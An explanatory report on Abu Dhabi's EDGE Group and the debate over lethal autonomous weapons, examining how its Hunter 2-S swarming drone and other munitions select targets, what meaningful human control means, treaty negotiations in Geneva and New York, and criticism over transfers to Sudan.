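# EDGE Group in the debate over lethal autonomous weapons

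## EDGE Group and the dispute over human control of weapons

EDGE Group is an arms and technology conglomerate based in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and owned by the Abu Dhabi government. Its companies make drones, missiles, guided bombs, armoured vehicles, naval vessels and jammers. Two of them, Halcon and ADASI, make most of the guided weapons and drones. EDGE markets the Hunter 2-S, a small attack drone, as able to work in a group whose members divide targets among themselves. Such marketing brings the company into the international dispute over how much of an attack decision people may hand to a machine, and whether states need a new treaty on autonomous weapons to settle the question.

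### A state arms maker that turned to exports

The UAE formed EDGE on 5 November 2019 by combining 25 of its defence manufacturers into one company. *UAE combines defence manufacturers into new Edge group* (Cranny-Evans) reported that EDGE's managing director, Faisal al-Bannai, wanted the merger to bring sovereignty in defence supply, a base of knowledge to build on "after the last barrel of oil", and exports of advanced technology. Al-Bannai now chairs the group and advises the UAE's president (Iskandarani, 2026, *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions*).

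EDGE has only recently reported exporting most of what it sells. It sold an estimated $4.8 billion of arms in 2020, nearly all of it to the UAE government, according to Harissi (2022), in *UAE invests in drones, robots as unmanned warfare takes off*. Its most lucrative deals at that time included almost $4 billion for maintaining military jets and $880 million for guided munitions. In February 2025, the chief executive, Hamad Al Marar, put exports at just over 20% of about $5 billion in annual revenue, in Zawya's *EDGE Group reports $5bln in annual revenue, 20% exports*. A year later, in Zawya's *EDGE reports $25bln in contracts under execution, supporting defence industry growth* (2026), he said that exports had made up more than 70% of the $5 billion that EDGE sold in 2025, and that the group employed 19,000 people.

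Together, those statements mean that either sales at home fell from about $4 billion to under $1.5 billion in a year, or EDGE changed how it counts. Draft accounts that EDGE Group filed with the German parliament's lobby register don't show which, because they don't split revenue between domestic and foreign buyers. They give total revenue of 16.2 billion dirhams for 2025, about $4.4 billion, and a profit of 531 million dirhams. The 70% is therefore best read as the company's own claim. Breaking Defense's *Middle East defense industry flexes its muscles with nine firms* explains that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which ranks arms makers, had for a time left EDGE out for lack of public data. SIPRI ranked it 37th in the world for 2024, with arms revenue of $4.7 billion, which is large for the region but small for the industry. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-Producing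 and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard, Tian and colleagues, 2026) puts the combined arms revenue of the hundred largest companies at $766 billion.

The UAE's armed forces are probably still EDGE's largest single customer. Al Marar said that about half of the $25 billion in contracts now under way is for export. The other half is for buyers at home, while the exports are spread over many countries. He argued in The National's *Conflicts spark urgency for arms delivery amid exports push, Edge CEO says* (2025) that the big powers are busy with one another and that other countries need somewhere to buy arms. He also told The National that EDGE was offering the Emirati forces more than 200 products and had already delivered over 120.

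EDGE is now focused on expanding in Europe. It opened a European headquarters in Paris in June 2026 and has bought into defence companies across the continent. Cabral's *Abu Dhabi's Edge teams up with Leonardo to target $4.64bn defence systems* (2026) reports that EDGE and the Italian arms maker Leonardo agreed that same month to pursue orders worth $4.64 billion, involving airborne radars and the M-346 jet. EDGE also lobbies in Berlin on a small scale. It declared spending of at most €30,000 for 2025 and no interest in any particular bill, according to the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

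War has helped EDGE market its products. Nearly 3,000 missiles and drones targeted the UAE during six months of conflict between the United States and Iran in 2026, and an EDGE executive told Iskandarani that being able to call products "battle proven" was "the absolute selling point". EDGE's export drive has also drawn criticism. Amnesty International said that paramilitaries in Sudan had used EDGE armoured vehicles. EDGE denies selling weapons used in Sudan, and the UAE denies backing the paramilitaries.

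In 2022 an EDGE director told Harissi that autonomy was one of the company's three pillars of investment, along with electronic warfare and smart munitions. In Gulf News' *UAE defence exports now reach 100 countries* (2026), Al Marar said that EDGE had more than 180 products ready to deploy and that all of them rely on artificial intelligence. A buyer or critic can learn very little from this about who chooses the targets, because AI can steer an aircraft or clean up a video image while a person makes every decision to fire.

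### When a weapon counts as autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* uses much the same wording, and adds that some such weapons have existed for years within narrow limits of type, running time, area and setting. One example is a ship's gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles. An autonomous weapon need not contain AI. Creutz (2026) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* that it can instead follow a fixed sequence of programmed steps, and gives the example of Perimeter, a Soviet system for launching a nuclear attack.

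People in the field describe the human role by its place in a "loop". If a person is in the loop, each attack needs their approval. If they are on the loop, they watch and can stop an attack. If they are out of the loop, they cannot intervene after switching the weapon on.

A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that circles an area until it finds or is given a target, then crashes into it. It counts as autonomous if software, rather than a person, selects the target. If an operator sees a fuel truck on the drone's video and marks it on the screen, the weapon falls outside the definition, even though the drone then steers itself into the truck. If the operator instead draws a box on a map, loads a description of what a fuel truck looks like, and launches the drone to search the box and dive on the first match, the weapon is autonomous. The airframe, camera and warhead can be identical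 in both cases, and the only difference may be a software setting that is not visible from outside.

This is why past incidents are hard to classify. The best-known one involves the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that allegedly hunted down fighters in Libya in 2020. According to *Killer Robots*, a page by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, a UN report said that operators had programmed such weapons to attack without a data connection. But a drone without a connection may still be flying at a target that a person marked before the link was lost. Creutz concludes that it remains unclear whether a fully autonomous weapon has ever killed anyone in battle, and notes that states and manufacturers seem unwilling to say.

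A swarm is a group of drones that exchange data and coordinate their movements or attacks. Swarming and autonomy in targeting are separate properties. Ten drones may share their positions only to avoid collisions, while an operator assigns a target to each. Or they may divide up a list of targets that a person has approved. If the swarm also finds the targets itself and attacks them without human approval, it is an autonomous weapon system.

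### What campaigners mean by meaningful human control

Most of the pressure for new law comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots* puts at over 270 non-governmental organisations working in more than 70 countries. Digital Watch and Creutz date the coalition to 2012, while PAX says it and other organisations founded the campaign in 2013. Human Rights Watch was also a founding member. PAX, which first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011, researches the arms and technology industries and lobbies for a treaty. The coalition's research arm, Automated Decision Research, tracks what governments say and which weapons companies announce. Much of the public monitoring of autonomous weapons comes from these groups, which openly campaign for new law.

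That goal is meaningful human control, which means that people should understand, limit and answer for each use of force, not just switch the weapon on. The fuel truck example shows how the several parts of this standard work.

The first issue is what the operator knows about the target and its surroundings. An operator who marks a truck on a screen knows which truck it is and can see whether a school bus is next to it, while one who loads a target description knows only what kind of object the drone will attack. According to PAX, the central problem is that, for a period after activation, the user does not know exactly where and when an attack will happen.

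Limits on time and area can narrow that gap. If the search area is one empty stretch of road and the search lasts ten minutes, the operator can predict fairly well what the drone will meet. If the drone searches a whole district for two hours, the prediction is close to worthless because civilians move around.

An operator can intervene only with a working data link and enough time to think. The standard therefore conflicts with one of the main military reasons for autonomy, which is that states want weapons that keep operating when jamming cuts the link between drone and operator. Autonomy is most useful to states in exactly the conditions where nobody can call the weapon off. Supervision also gets harder as the number of drones grows, because a person who can judge one drone's attack may have to trust the drones when twenty attack at once.

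The last part is accountability, which requires that someone made a decision for which a court or a commander can hold them responsible. PAX argues that with autonomous weapons it is unclear who that would be.

Human control requires more than having a human in the loop. An operator who has two seconds to approve a target that software proposes, and who cannot see the surroundings, is in the loop but has very little control.

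The draft that diplomats in Geneva have worked on would instead require "appropriate human judgement and control", as quoted in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, a commentary by the British disarmament group Article 36 on the September 2025 text. "Meaningful" implies a minimum standard for every weapon, while "appropriate" can vary with the circumstances, so a government could argue that very little control is appropriate for some weapons in some places. The effect of the phrase would then depend largely on what the rest of the text requires. Article 36 seems fairly relaxed about the wording and calls such requirements vital, but it objects that the draft does not ban autonomous weapons that target people.

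### A ban for some weapons, rules for the rest

Most current proposals have two tiers. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, and would regulate the rest to keep people involved. In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended that states conclude such a binding treaty by 2026. Creutz counts Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands among the approach's leading supporters. She finds that many African, Latin American and Caribbean states would prefer to ban all lethal autonomous weapons.

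Supporters of a two-tier approach disagree about which weapons to ban and which to regulate. Stop Killer Robots would ban all systems that do not allow for meaningful human control and all systems that use sensors to target humans. A loitering munition that searches for human shapes would therefore be illegal everywhere. If the ban covers only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, a government could defend using the same munition on a battlefield without civilians. A munition that searches for radar stations could be regulated rather than banned under either version, with limits on where and for how long it may search.

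Russia, Israel and the United States see no need for new binding rules because humanitarian law already covers every weapon. It forbids attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive for the military gain. In their view, a machine that cannot meet those tests is already unlawful to use, and banning one that can meet them would give up real benefits. States that develop such weapons say the weapons spare soldiers' lives, process data faster than people, keep working under jamming and may strike more accurately. Some governments and commentators claim that machines could follow the law better than humans.

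The campaigners reply that humanitarian law and the rules on state responsibility do not cover the risks. The two sides still share some ground. The expert group in Geneva has adopted eleven guiding principles, which confirm that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. The sides disagree about whether a commander can make the required judgements in advance, for a class of targets, before knowing which object the weapon will hit or who will be near it. If so, existing law may be enough for weapons with tight limits. If those judgements need facts that exist only at the moment of attack, the law assumes a person who is no longer there, and a rule making that assumption explicit would add something. This second view looks stronger for long searches over inhabited areas than for a ship's gun at sea.

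### Consensus in Geneva, majority vote in New York

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms with excessive or indiscriminate effects. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on the subject, whose chair keeps an evolving draft of possible rules, the "rolling text". The CCW decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft ready for negotiation, but Article 36 thought it close to likely that Russia, the United States or others would block the move. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few objections cannot stop a resolution that most states support. Resolutions on autonomous weapons go first to its disarmament committee, the First Committee, and then to the full Assembly, where each member, including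 the UAE, has one vote. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted one with 166 votes in favour, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against.

Consensus has some advantages. The CCW banned blinding laser weapons before they came into wide use, and a rule that the major military powers accept has more effect on the battlefield than one they ignore. The General Assembly can act without those powers, but its disarmament resolutions are recommendations. Its 2024 resolution set up informal consultations in New York. Even if a majority there negotiated a treaty, it would bind only the states that chose to join.

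## How EDGE's swarms and loitering munitions choose and attack targets

EDGE has published little about who or what picks the Hunter 2-S's targets, which determines whether a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict the drone. The main evidence is two brochures, some interviews from the drone's launch in February 2022, and a press release from 2023.

### Two versions of the Hunter 2-S

The Hunter 2-S is a small, electric fixed-wing drone that carries a 2 kg payload and launches from tubes on the back of a truck. The figures in Halcon's sales brochure, *Hunter 2-S* (2022), differ a good deal from those in its next edition (2023). The maximum flight distance in the table below is speed multiplied by endurance.

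| | 2022 brochure | 2023 brochure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take-off weight | 8 kg | up to 13 kg |
| Wingspan | 1.44 m | 2.2 m |
| Cruising speed | 80 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Endurance | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Longest flight | 40 km | 67.5 km |
| Communication range | 10 km | 50 km |
| Launch rate | 21 drones in 60 seconds | 64 drones in 5 minutes |

Communication range matters most for human control. If it flew straight out, the 2022 drone would have lost contact in less than eight minutes, with three quarters of its flight left. The 2023 version would stay in contact for about 33 minutes. By the 2023 figures, a person could approve an attack just before it happens over most of the drone's reach, unless jamming or terrain breaks the link. Neither brochure states whether an attack requires a person's approval.

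### One mission, from launch to attack

People presumably choose the area and order the launch, though EDGE doesn't describe this stage. Saeed Al Mansoori, Halcon's chief executive at the time, said in an interview published by the trade site C4ISRNET that the system could fire and control 36 drones, and that the company was aiming for up to 70 from one truck. He didn't say how many people operate it.

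Once in the air, the drones use software to keep formation, each tracking its position relative to the others. Keeping formation does not involve choosing a target. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, likewise treats swarm control separately from software that guides a weapon onto its target. Al Mansoori also described a main channel that gives each drone "a certain mission to fly to the target". He did not say whether a ground station or the drones work out those missions.

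EDGE's 2023 press release, reproduced in Mid-East.Info's *EDGE Group's Milrem Robotics Unveils UGV Equipped with Hunter 2-S Swarming Drones* (2023), describes the drone as following a flight plan by itself and then circling while "seeking and classifying targets". So software does the searching and at least some of the classifying. EDGE hasn't said what the drone can recognise or how often it makes mistakes, and neither brochure lists a camera. Al Mansoori says the drones carry friend-or-foe identification. Such systems usually work by radio, with friendly equipment sending back a coded reply. They protect only a force's own vehicles, because a civilian lorry, like an enemy vehicle, sends no reply.

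The public account is vaguest about how targets are identified. "Once the target is identified, a decision is made among the swarm," Al Mansoori said in Breaking Defense's *Swarming drones in Abu Dhabi* (2022). The drones use the target's size, shape and category to calculate how many of them are needed to destroy it, "like two or four or five", and then dive. He didn't say whether a person or software identifies the target. An operator may mark it on a video feed, software may propose it for an operator to confirm, or software may recognise it and attack without human approval. Only in the last case would the Hunter 2-S be an autonomous weapon system.

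Deciding how many drones to send is different from choosing the target. Suppose an operator marks three armoured vehicles in a convoy, and the swarm's software sends two drones at each of the lighter ones and four at the heaviest. Military planners call this matching of weapons to targets "weaponeering". Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (2022) that a swarm like this one shifts part of weaponeering to the moment of attack, and that this is not necessarily unlawful. He assumed from media reports that a human operator selects the target. Al Mansoori's words are consistent with his assumption but don't confirm it.

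Allocation still affects the risk to anyone nearby. Five drones carry 10 kg of payload and two carry 4 kg, so an operator who accepts the risk to a roadside house expecting two drones has underestimated it if the swarm sends five. Allocation also requires information about the target's size and type. If the drones get that information from their own sensors, they have some of the ability they would need to find targets unaided. That is a good reason to ask about the approval step, but it isn't evidence that Halcon left it out.

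*How UAE-made drone swarms can defeat enemy ground targets* (Gupta, 2022) quotes a Halcon design engineer as saying, "If one drone misses the target, other drones will be able to identify it." This suggests that software recognises the target, at least on the second attempt. In a convoy of similar trucks, the next drone could choose the wrong one. EDGE hasn't said whether the original approval would cover the next drone's attack.

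According to the 2023 press release, the drones circle "until engagement by a man-in-the-loop". Army Technology's *Hunter 2-S Autonomous Aerial Loitering Munition, UAE* explains that a remote pilot designates the target and starts the engagement. What happens after that is undisclosed. Nasu asked whether the drones would break off and resume circling if the camera image didn't match the chosen target or if civilians appeared beside it, but the brochures and the press release don't cover this.

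Nasu also treated the Hunter 2-S as a weapon against equipment, which he thought would spare it some ethical criticism. That description now looks doubtful, because Halcon's brochure, issued about half a year later, lists a fragmentation warhead, which armies commonly use against people as well as light vehicles. Army Technology also lists "soft targets" among the things the drone can destroy.

### How far an approval at launch can stretch

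A drone may strike up to 45 minutes and 67.5 km of flight after an officer approves the attack at launch. Suppose a scout reports a fuel truck at a crossroads 45 km from the launcher, and an officer approves an attack on it and launches a drone, which arrives half an hour later. If the truck has been driving at 40 km/h, it could be anywhere within 20 km of the crossroads, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The drone has 15 minutes left to search for something that fits the description. It may find the right truck parked outside a clinic, or it may find a different truck that also fits the description.

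A time limit greatly reduces the area where the truck could be. If an operator confirms the truck five minutes before the strike, it can have moved only about 3.3 km, which leaves an area of 35 square kilometres. The software could instead limit the area directly by calling off any attack outside a two-kilometre box around the crossroads. The officer would then need to know only what is in the box, but the truck could escape by driving out of it. EDGE mentions no such limits in its brochures for the Hunter 2-S.

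The gap between approval and strike also matters legally. Sari (2026), in a paper on target selection by autonomous weapons, argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object the attacker selects. On this view, approving "a fuel truck" half an hour in advance only partly meets that duty. Sari also argues that definitions should depend less on the words connecting target identification and selection, and more on how the operator and system divide the work. EDGE's material is vague about that division.

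### Flying to a point and recognising a target

Many of EDGE's other guided weapons do not need target recognition. *Future Technology for Defence. Now*, EDGE Group's product catalogue, lists the flight control of RASH-1M, a small gliding munition, as "fully autonomous" and its targeting as "fixed coordinates". A person enters a position, and satellite and inertial guidance steer the munition there. It hits whatever is at that position when it arrives, without selecting a target itself. The word "autonomous" in EDGE's marketing therefore often refers only to steering. The larger RASH-2M can also attack a "target of opportunity" with the same guidance, which probably means the crew can enter new coordinates at short notice.

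The Shadow 25 and Shadow 50, attack drones made by ADASI, seem closer to this type. When they were shown in 2021, Defense News reported that they navigate by satellite and can switch to video where GPS doesn't work. A drone uses video navigation to work out its own position, which doesn't by itself enable it to find targets.

The drones in ADASI's QX family do point sensors at the target. The four small models range from the 3 kg QX-1, which flies for 20 minutes, to the QX-4, which flies for 90. An ADASI manager told Defense News that each drone identifies targets with its own camera and passes the information through software to a guided munition, which has its own camera for the final approach. The company also mentioned AI targeting software in its announcement. But the catalogue lists an on-board video feed for the QX-1, so a soldier could well be watching and choosing targets.

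In 2021, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a think tank, told Defense News that states and armed groups could already obtain short-range loitering munitions, such as quadcopters, with increasingly advanced algorithms. He thought a fast, long-range munition that could make its own attack decisions was much harder to build, because few countries had the technology. The software has since become much easier to get, but his distinction still helps in reading EDGE's brochures, because cameras that can lock onto a vehicle are far more common than weapons that manufacturers would trust to choose which vehicle to attack.

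The Hunter 2-S also comes mounted on THeMIS, a tracked ground robot made by Milrem Robotics, an Estonian company that belongs to EDGE. The robot can drive between set points, follow a soldier and avoid obstacles. A photograph suggested that it carries four drones, according to Breaking Defense's *In a first, UAE's loitering munitions integrated* (2023). Milrem's research director, Jüri Pajuste, said that units could move it closer to the enemy to hit nearby targets faster, or go further behind the lines "to find suitable targets". Searching deeper means a longer flight, which leaves more time for the situation to change and puts more strain on the radio link.

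### Orders and the 2026 war

The UAE armed forces ordered the Hunter 2-S, Hunter 5 and Hunter 10 at an arms fair in February 2023 for AED 1.1 billion, about $300 million. The contract, which EDGE announced in *EDGE Awarded Contract Worth AED 1.1 Billion to Supply HUNTER Loitering Munitions*, has no breakdown by model. Binnie (2023) reported that ADASI received an AED 1.33 billion order for Shadow munitions at the same fair.

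These orders are weak evidence of what the weapons could do at the time. When Halcon unveiled the swarm a year earlier, it had launched a single drone from its tube, and it planned to test the complete system in 2023 and start production by 2025. EDR Magazine's *Dubai Air Show 2023* (2023) described all three Hunters as already in production that November. That claim was at best premature for the Hunter 5, because Binnie's *Edge unveils Hunter 5 loitering munition prototype in test video* reported that a company video showed a prototype making its first test flight that same month, with fixed wheels and a hand-started engine.

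The 2026 war with Iran hasn't settled much about the Hunter 2-S either. In Breaking Defense's *EDGE CEO talks company's role in Iran conflict, plus future partnerships* (2026), EDGE's chief executive, Hamad Al Marar, was asked which EDGE systems had defended the UAE. He named SKYSHIELD and NAVCONTROL, which jam or mislead drones, and added that locally made systems, "not necessarily EDGE", had made 80–85% of the drone interceptions. The company had earlier credited its own systems with more than 85% in The National's *More than 85% of Iran's drone strikes on UAE thwarted by Edge* (2026). Both figures seem to be mostly about jamming, which Khaleej Times' *UAE-made jammers stopped 85% of Iranian drones amid nearly 3,000 attacks* (2026) gives as the explanation in its headline, so they aren't evidence of how EDGE's attack drones choose targets.

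EDGE executives also told the magazine Monocle that Shadow munitions had been used extensively against incoming Iranian projectiles (*Edge Group, the defence conglomerate driving the UAE's fast-growing arms industry*, 2026). This is a surprising use for a drone built to circle over an area and strike. Al Marar didn't mention the Shadow among the systems he named, though his list wasn't complete.

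The UAE also attacked Iran directly. National industry was largely missing from those strikes, according to an Intelligence Online headline, *Les Émirats frappent l'Iran, mais l'industrie nationale est aux abonnés absents* (2026). Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) reports that Iran accused the UAE of bombing Iranian islands with Turkish Akinci drones. Al Marar said a month later that EDGE was still fitting its weapons to the Akinci, so the bombs were probably not EDGE's.

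The best physical evidence of Emirati attack drones comes from *Emirati One-way Attack (OWA) Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in Iran & Sudan* (Ball, 2026). Ball dates their first documented use in Iran to 20 March and found that two of the models share an engine built similarly to the one in EDGE's Shadow 50-P. This is only weak evidence of a link to EDGE, since different manufacturers can buy or copy the same small engine. None of these accounts describes a Hunter 2-S being used in combat.

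### What the company says about human approval

EDGE's clearest statement about the Hunter 2-S is the man-in-the-loop sentence in the product description in its 2023 release. Neither executive quoted in the release, Pajuste or Halcon's Wim Strydom, mentions human approval. At the 2022 launch, Al Mansoori praised the drones' "level of autonomy", although the same announcement, in Defense Advancement's *Swarming Drones Application for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, described the swarm as "being directed to its target".

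Descriptions of related models make the sentence more credible. According to EDR Magazine, the jammer-hunting Hunter 2-SJ sends what it finds to a ground station, where an operator assesses the data, designates a target and clears the attack. The naval Hunter-N also waits for an operator, and Army Recognition's *United Arab Emirates Edge Group company designs Hunter 10 loitering munition* (2024) describes the Hunter 10 as having human-in-the-loop control. These descriptions probably all come from EDGE, so they are better evidence that its message is consistent than that it is true. Still, a person most likely approves attacks in the Hunter 2-S as EDGE now sells it. It is unknown whether a customer can switch that step off, or what the drone does when jamming cuts the link.

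Approval may also be little more than a formality in a full swarm. Drones that fly to the edge of their radio range have about 12 minutes of flight left. If 64 drones are sent, two per target, a single operator would have about 22 seconds for each of the 32 targets. With the four drones on a THeMIS, the same operator would face two targets at most. EDGE hasn't said whether an operator approves each target separately or a whole group at once.

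Newer swarm software may again change how work is divided between operators and drones. SIRBAI, an Abu Dhabi company, launched a swarm system in January 2026. Zawya's *SIRBAI launches Middle East's first AI-powered autonomous drone swarm technology* (2026) says the system keeps drones coordinated under jamming "while maintaining operator oversight when required". The phrase does not specify when oversight is required, so it is weaker than a promise that someone approves each attack.

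SIRBAI is EDGE's partner, and there is no sign that EDGE owns it. Its launch announcement doesn't name an owner but says some of the technology came from the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research body. EDR Magazine's *SIRBAI Partners with EDGE to advance AI-Powered swarming capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute's chief executive signed the partnership agreement with EDGE. This suggests that SIRBAI belongs to the institute or is close to it. The two companies plan to put SIRBAI's software, including target recognition, on EDGE's drones. They didn't mention the Hunter 2-S, so SIRBAI's claims can't be treated as facts about that system.

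In October 2026, EDGE helped run a UAE Navy trial in which the US Navy took part. Uncrewed boats carried out reconnaissance and protection missions, and EDGE supplied a command centre, a drone interceptor and a targeting system called HADAF, which it says is based on military doctrine and rules of engagement. Al Marar said afterwards in Naval Today's *EDGE supports UAE Navy trial of autonomous systems* (2026) that the aim was to link every system under one command, so that people set the mission and AI handles "how it is carried out". His description of the human role fits a mission to sink a particular boat, where people have chosen the target, but it could also fit a mission to protect a harbour for the night in which software decides which boats to attack.

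## What campaigners and researchers say about EDGE's weapons

PAX and Stop Killer Robots have apparently never named EDGE, Halcon, ADASI or Milrem in their published work on autonomous weapons. Critics who do name EDGE mostly object to who ends up with its weapons and say much less about how those weapons choose targets.

### Missing from the campaigners' examples

*Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), written for PAX and Automated Decision Research, the research arm of Stop Killer Robots, describes ten weapons as examples of where autonomy was heading. They include the Turkish Kargu, Israel's Mini Harpy and two Russian weapons, but nothing from EDGE. This is partly because the paper came out in December 2021, two months before Halcon unveiled the Hunter 2-S, but EDGE had already shown its QX and Shadow drones. Kayser also wrote that nearly every country with a substantial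 arms industry was adding autonomous functions to its products, which would cover the UAE without naming it.

The weapons systems monitor that Automated Decision Research launched in 2023 is the most likely place for a mention of EDGE. Stop Killer Robots says the monitor covers both existing weapons and ones that makers have only announced, so the Hunter 2-S would qualify. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 Automated Decision Research year in summary* gives the number of weapons in the monitor as 25 but doesn't list them, so it is unclear whether any are Emirati. An entry wouldn't amount to an accusation, because the campaign doesn't consider all 25 to be autonomous weapons.

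The same uncertainty applies to Autonomous Weapons Watch, a database run by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute's *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) refers readers to the database for a fuller list and names five manufacturers as examples: Anduril (United States), Norinco (China), STM (Turkey), Elbit Systems (Israel) and Kalashnikov (Russia). None is Emirati, but Anduril became EDGE's partner in a drone venture a year later.

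In January 2024, Human Rights Watch named the four states that had voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons and the eleven, including the UAE, that had abstained. It said five of the fifteen were investing heavily in military AI to develop such weapons: China, India, Iran, Israel and Turkey. It did not include the UAE among the five, although EDGE had announced the country's $300 million order for Hunter drones eleven months earlier.

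My best reading is that the Human Rights Watch article leaves the UAE off its list because EDGE rarely came up among campaigners at the time. The omission doesn't show that Human Rights Watch had studied the Emirati programme and found it small. The article gives no spending figures, and its list also leaves out Russia, a much better-known developer that voted against the resolution.

Stop Killer Robots hasn't said that the Hunter 2-S searches for people and attacks them without approval. The campaign's general demand is a ban on weapons that use sensors to target people, which would cover the Hunter 2-S if it worked this way.

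A few researchers outside the campaigns have discussed EDGE's drones by name, and Hitoshi Nasu's legal analysis of the Hunter 2-S is probably the most detailed. Defense News noted that EDGE's QX drones lack facial recognition, so they couldn't search for a particular person by face, though this doesn't rule out software that recognises a human shape.

### Classifying a weapon from its brochure

Monitors can rarely test a weapon, so they work mostly from what manufacturers and armies publish. The most detailed work of this kind is *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), by Tom Watts of Royal Holloway, University of London, and Ingvild Bode of the University of Southern Denmark. It describes 24 loitering munitions using brochures, defence ministries' press releases, news reports, older catalogues and social media posts. Each entry separates claims about how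 the weapon flies from claims about how it attacks and what its operator controls.

This helps because manufacturers use "autonomous" for all of these. WB Group, the Polish maker of the Warmate, advertises a "fully autonomous attack mode", but most likely a person still chooses the target. The mode works on a "selected target" that the drone follows by video, and WB Group says the operator has full control of the strike. Israel's Mini Harpy can reportedly attack radar transmitters by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon in that mode, but it needs an operator's guidance when it uses its camera against targets that emit no signal.

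The catalogue accompanying *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) contains no Emirati-made weapon. If its method were applied to the Hunter 2-S, EDGE Group's 2023 statement that a "man-in-the-loop" engages the target would count for more than the company's phrase "autonomous unmanned aerial vehicle", which could refer to flight alone. The report found that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as needing human authorisation to strike, and that such weapons can't neatly be classed as autonomous. The Hunter 2-S would probably have been placed in this group.

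News reports add less evidence than their number suggests. The Defense Post's *UAE Unveils Hunter 2-S Swarming Drone in Abu Dhabi* (2022) carries the same quotation from Saeed Al Mansoori about the swarm's decisions that Breaking Defense published, but identifies him as chief executive of EDGE rather than Halcon. A monitor citing both articles would still be relying on one person's statement.

Companies also have reasons to slant their descriptions. Kayser observed that some use "autonomy" to sound innovative, while others stress human decisions, perhaps with the political debate in mind. EDGE has described the Hunter 2-S in both ways.

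Even a careful catalogue of weapons lists what they can supposedly do, with little information about how soldiers use them. Watts and Bode caution that they have neither operated the weapons nor observed tests, and that they don't know the rules of engagement. An army might own a drone with an autonomous mode and forbid its use, or switch off an approval step that the manufacturer advertises. Watts and Bode cite a video that appears to show an American Switchblade 300 attacking a Russian tank in Ukraine. Viewers can identify the weapon and the target from such a video, but they can't tell who or what chose the tank.

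That is probably one reason Stop Killer Robots knew of no verified autonomous attack at the end of 2023, even though Ukraine had reportedly used its Saker Scout drone in an autonomous mode.

### Why the catalogue has no Emirati weapon

Watts and Bode could have included Emirati weapons. A month after their catalogue appeared, *Database of One-Way Attack Drones* (Gettinger, 2023) listed nine from EDGE, five made by ADASI and four by Halcon, including the Hunter 2-S. But Watts and Bode wanted a sample rather than a complete list. They chose weapons from long-established producers such as Israel, from newer ones such as Turkey and Poland, and from recent wars, so a new drone without a combat record could easily be left out. Their sample covers ten countries, whereas earlier research they cite identified up to 24 producing countries.

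The catalogue does mention one defence company based in the UAE, Tawazun, which worked with WB Group to develop the Warmate 2, a larger version of WB Group's drone.

Gettinger's database is more useful for finding EDGE's weapons than for assessing them, because it records their size, range and speed but not their autonomy. It also lists the Hunter 2-S's range as 10 km, which Halcon's 2022 brochure gives as the drone's communication range, not the distance it can fly. The drone can fly farther than that, so the database leaves out the part of the flight in which the operator may have lost contact.

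Ownership also makes EDGE's weapons harder to count. Novichkov reported in *UMEX 2024* that Milrem, an Estonian company majority-owned by EDGE, had shown its THeMIS robot with 14 of Halcon's small Hunter SP munitions. A database sorted by country could reasonably list this combination under either Estonia or the UAE.

Bode and Watts make an argument that is relevant to weapons of this kind, although it isn't about EDGE. They think human approval can become a formality when a drone's sensors find the targets and the drone can search a wide area for a long time. They want a treaty that requires a person to assess each target in real time, limits the area and duration of a search, and bans the use of machine learning in targeting. They published their report with the campaign group Article 36, so it is advocacy as well as research. But their factual findings don't depend on the treaty proposal,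 and neither does their request that states release more detail about how operators control these weapons and what training they receive. The UAE could release these details for the Hunter 2-S without changing the drone.

### Who might receive the drones

The most specific criticism of EDGE concerns arms transfers. Amnesty International (2024) reported in November that Sudan's Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting the army, were using Nimr Ajban armoured personnel carriers made by EDGE. The vehicles carried Galix, a French defensive system, and Amnesty judged that this likely broke the UN arms embargo on Darfur. *Weapons system found in Sudan is likely violation of U.N. arms embargo* (Khaled, 2024) reports that Amnesty's researchers had verified social media photographs of vehicles that the Sudanese army had captured or destroyed. Amnesty's secretary general, Agnès Callamard,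 called on all countries to stop supplying either side, directly or indirectly.

Photographs like these are strong evidence of who made a vehicle but weaker evidence of who sent it. EDGE denies selling weapons used in Sudan. That could be literally true even if the vehicles came from its factory, because a buyer could have passed them on.

Amnesty's findings are relevant to who might one day operate EDGE's drones, but not to how the drones choose targets, because the findings concern armoured personnel carriers, which are not autonomous weapons. Human control of the drones wouldn't protect civilians from an operator who wants to kill them, because that operator could approve every strike.

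The Intercept's *Anduril Partners With UAE Bomb Maker Accused of Arming Sudan’s Genocide* (2025) describes further cases. Jean-Baptiste Gallopin, a Human Rights Watch researcher, told the outlet that the RSF had made widespread use of Nimr vehicles. He also said that ADASI's name appeared on crates of Serbian-made 120 mm munitions, which the RSF has used, including to arm some of its quadcopters. The munitions are more closely connected to EDGE's drone business than the vehicles are, but ADASI's name on the crates doesn't show that it supplied the quadcopters or that they select their own targets.

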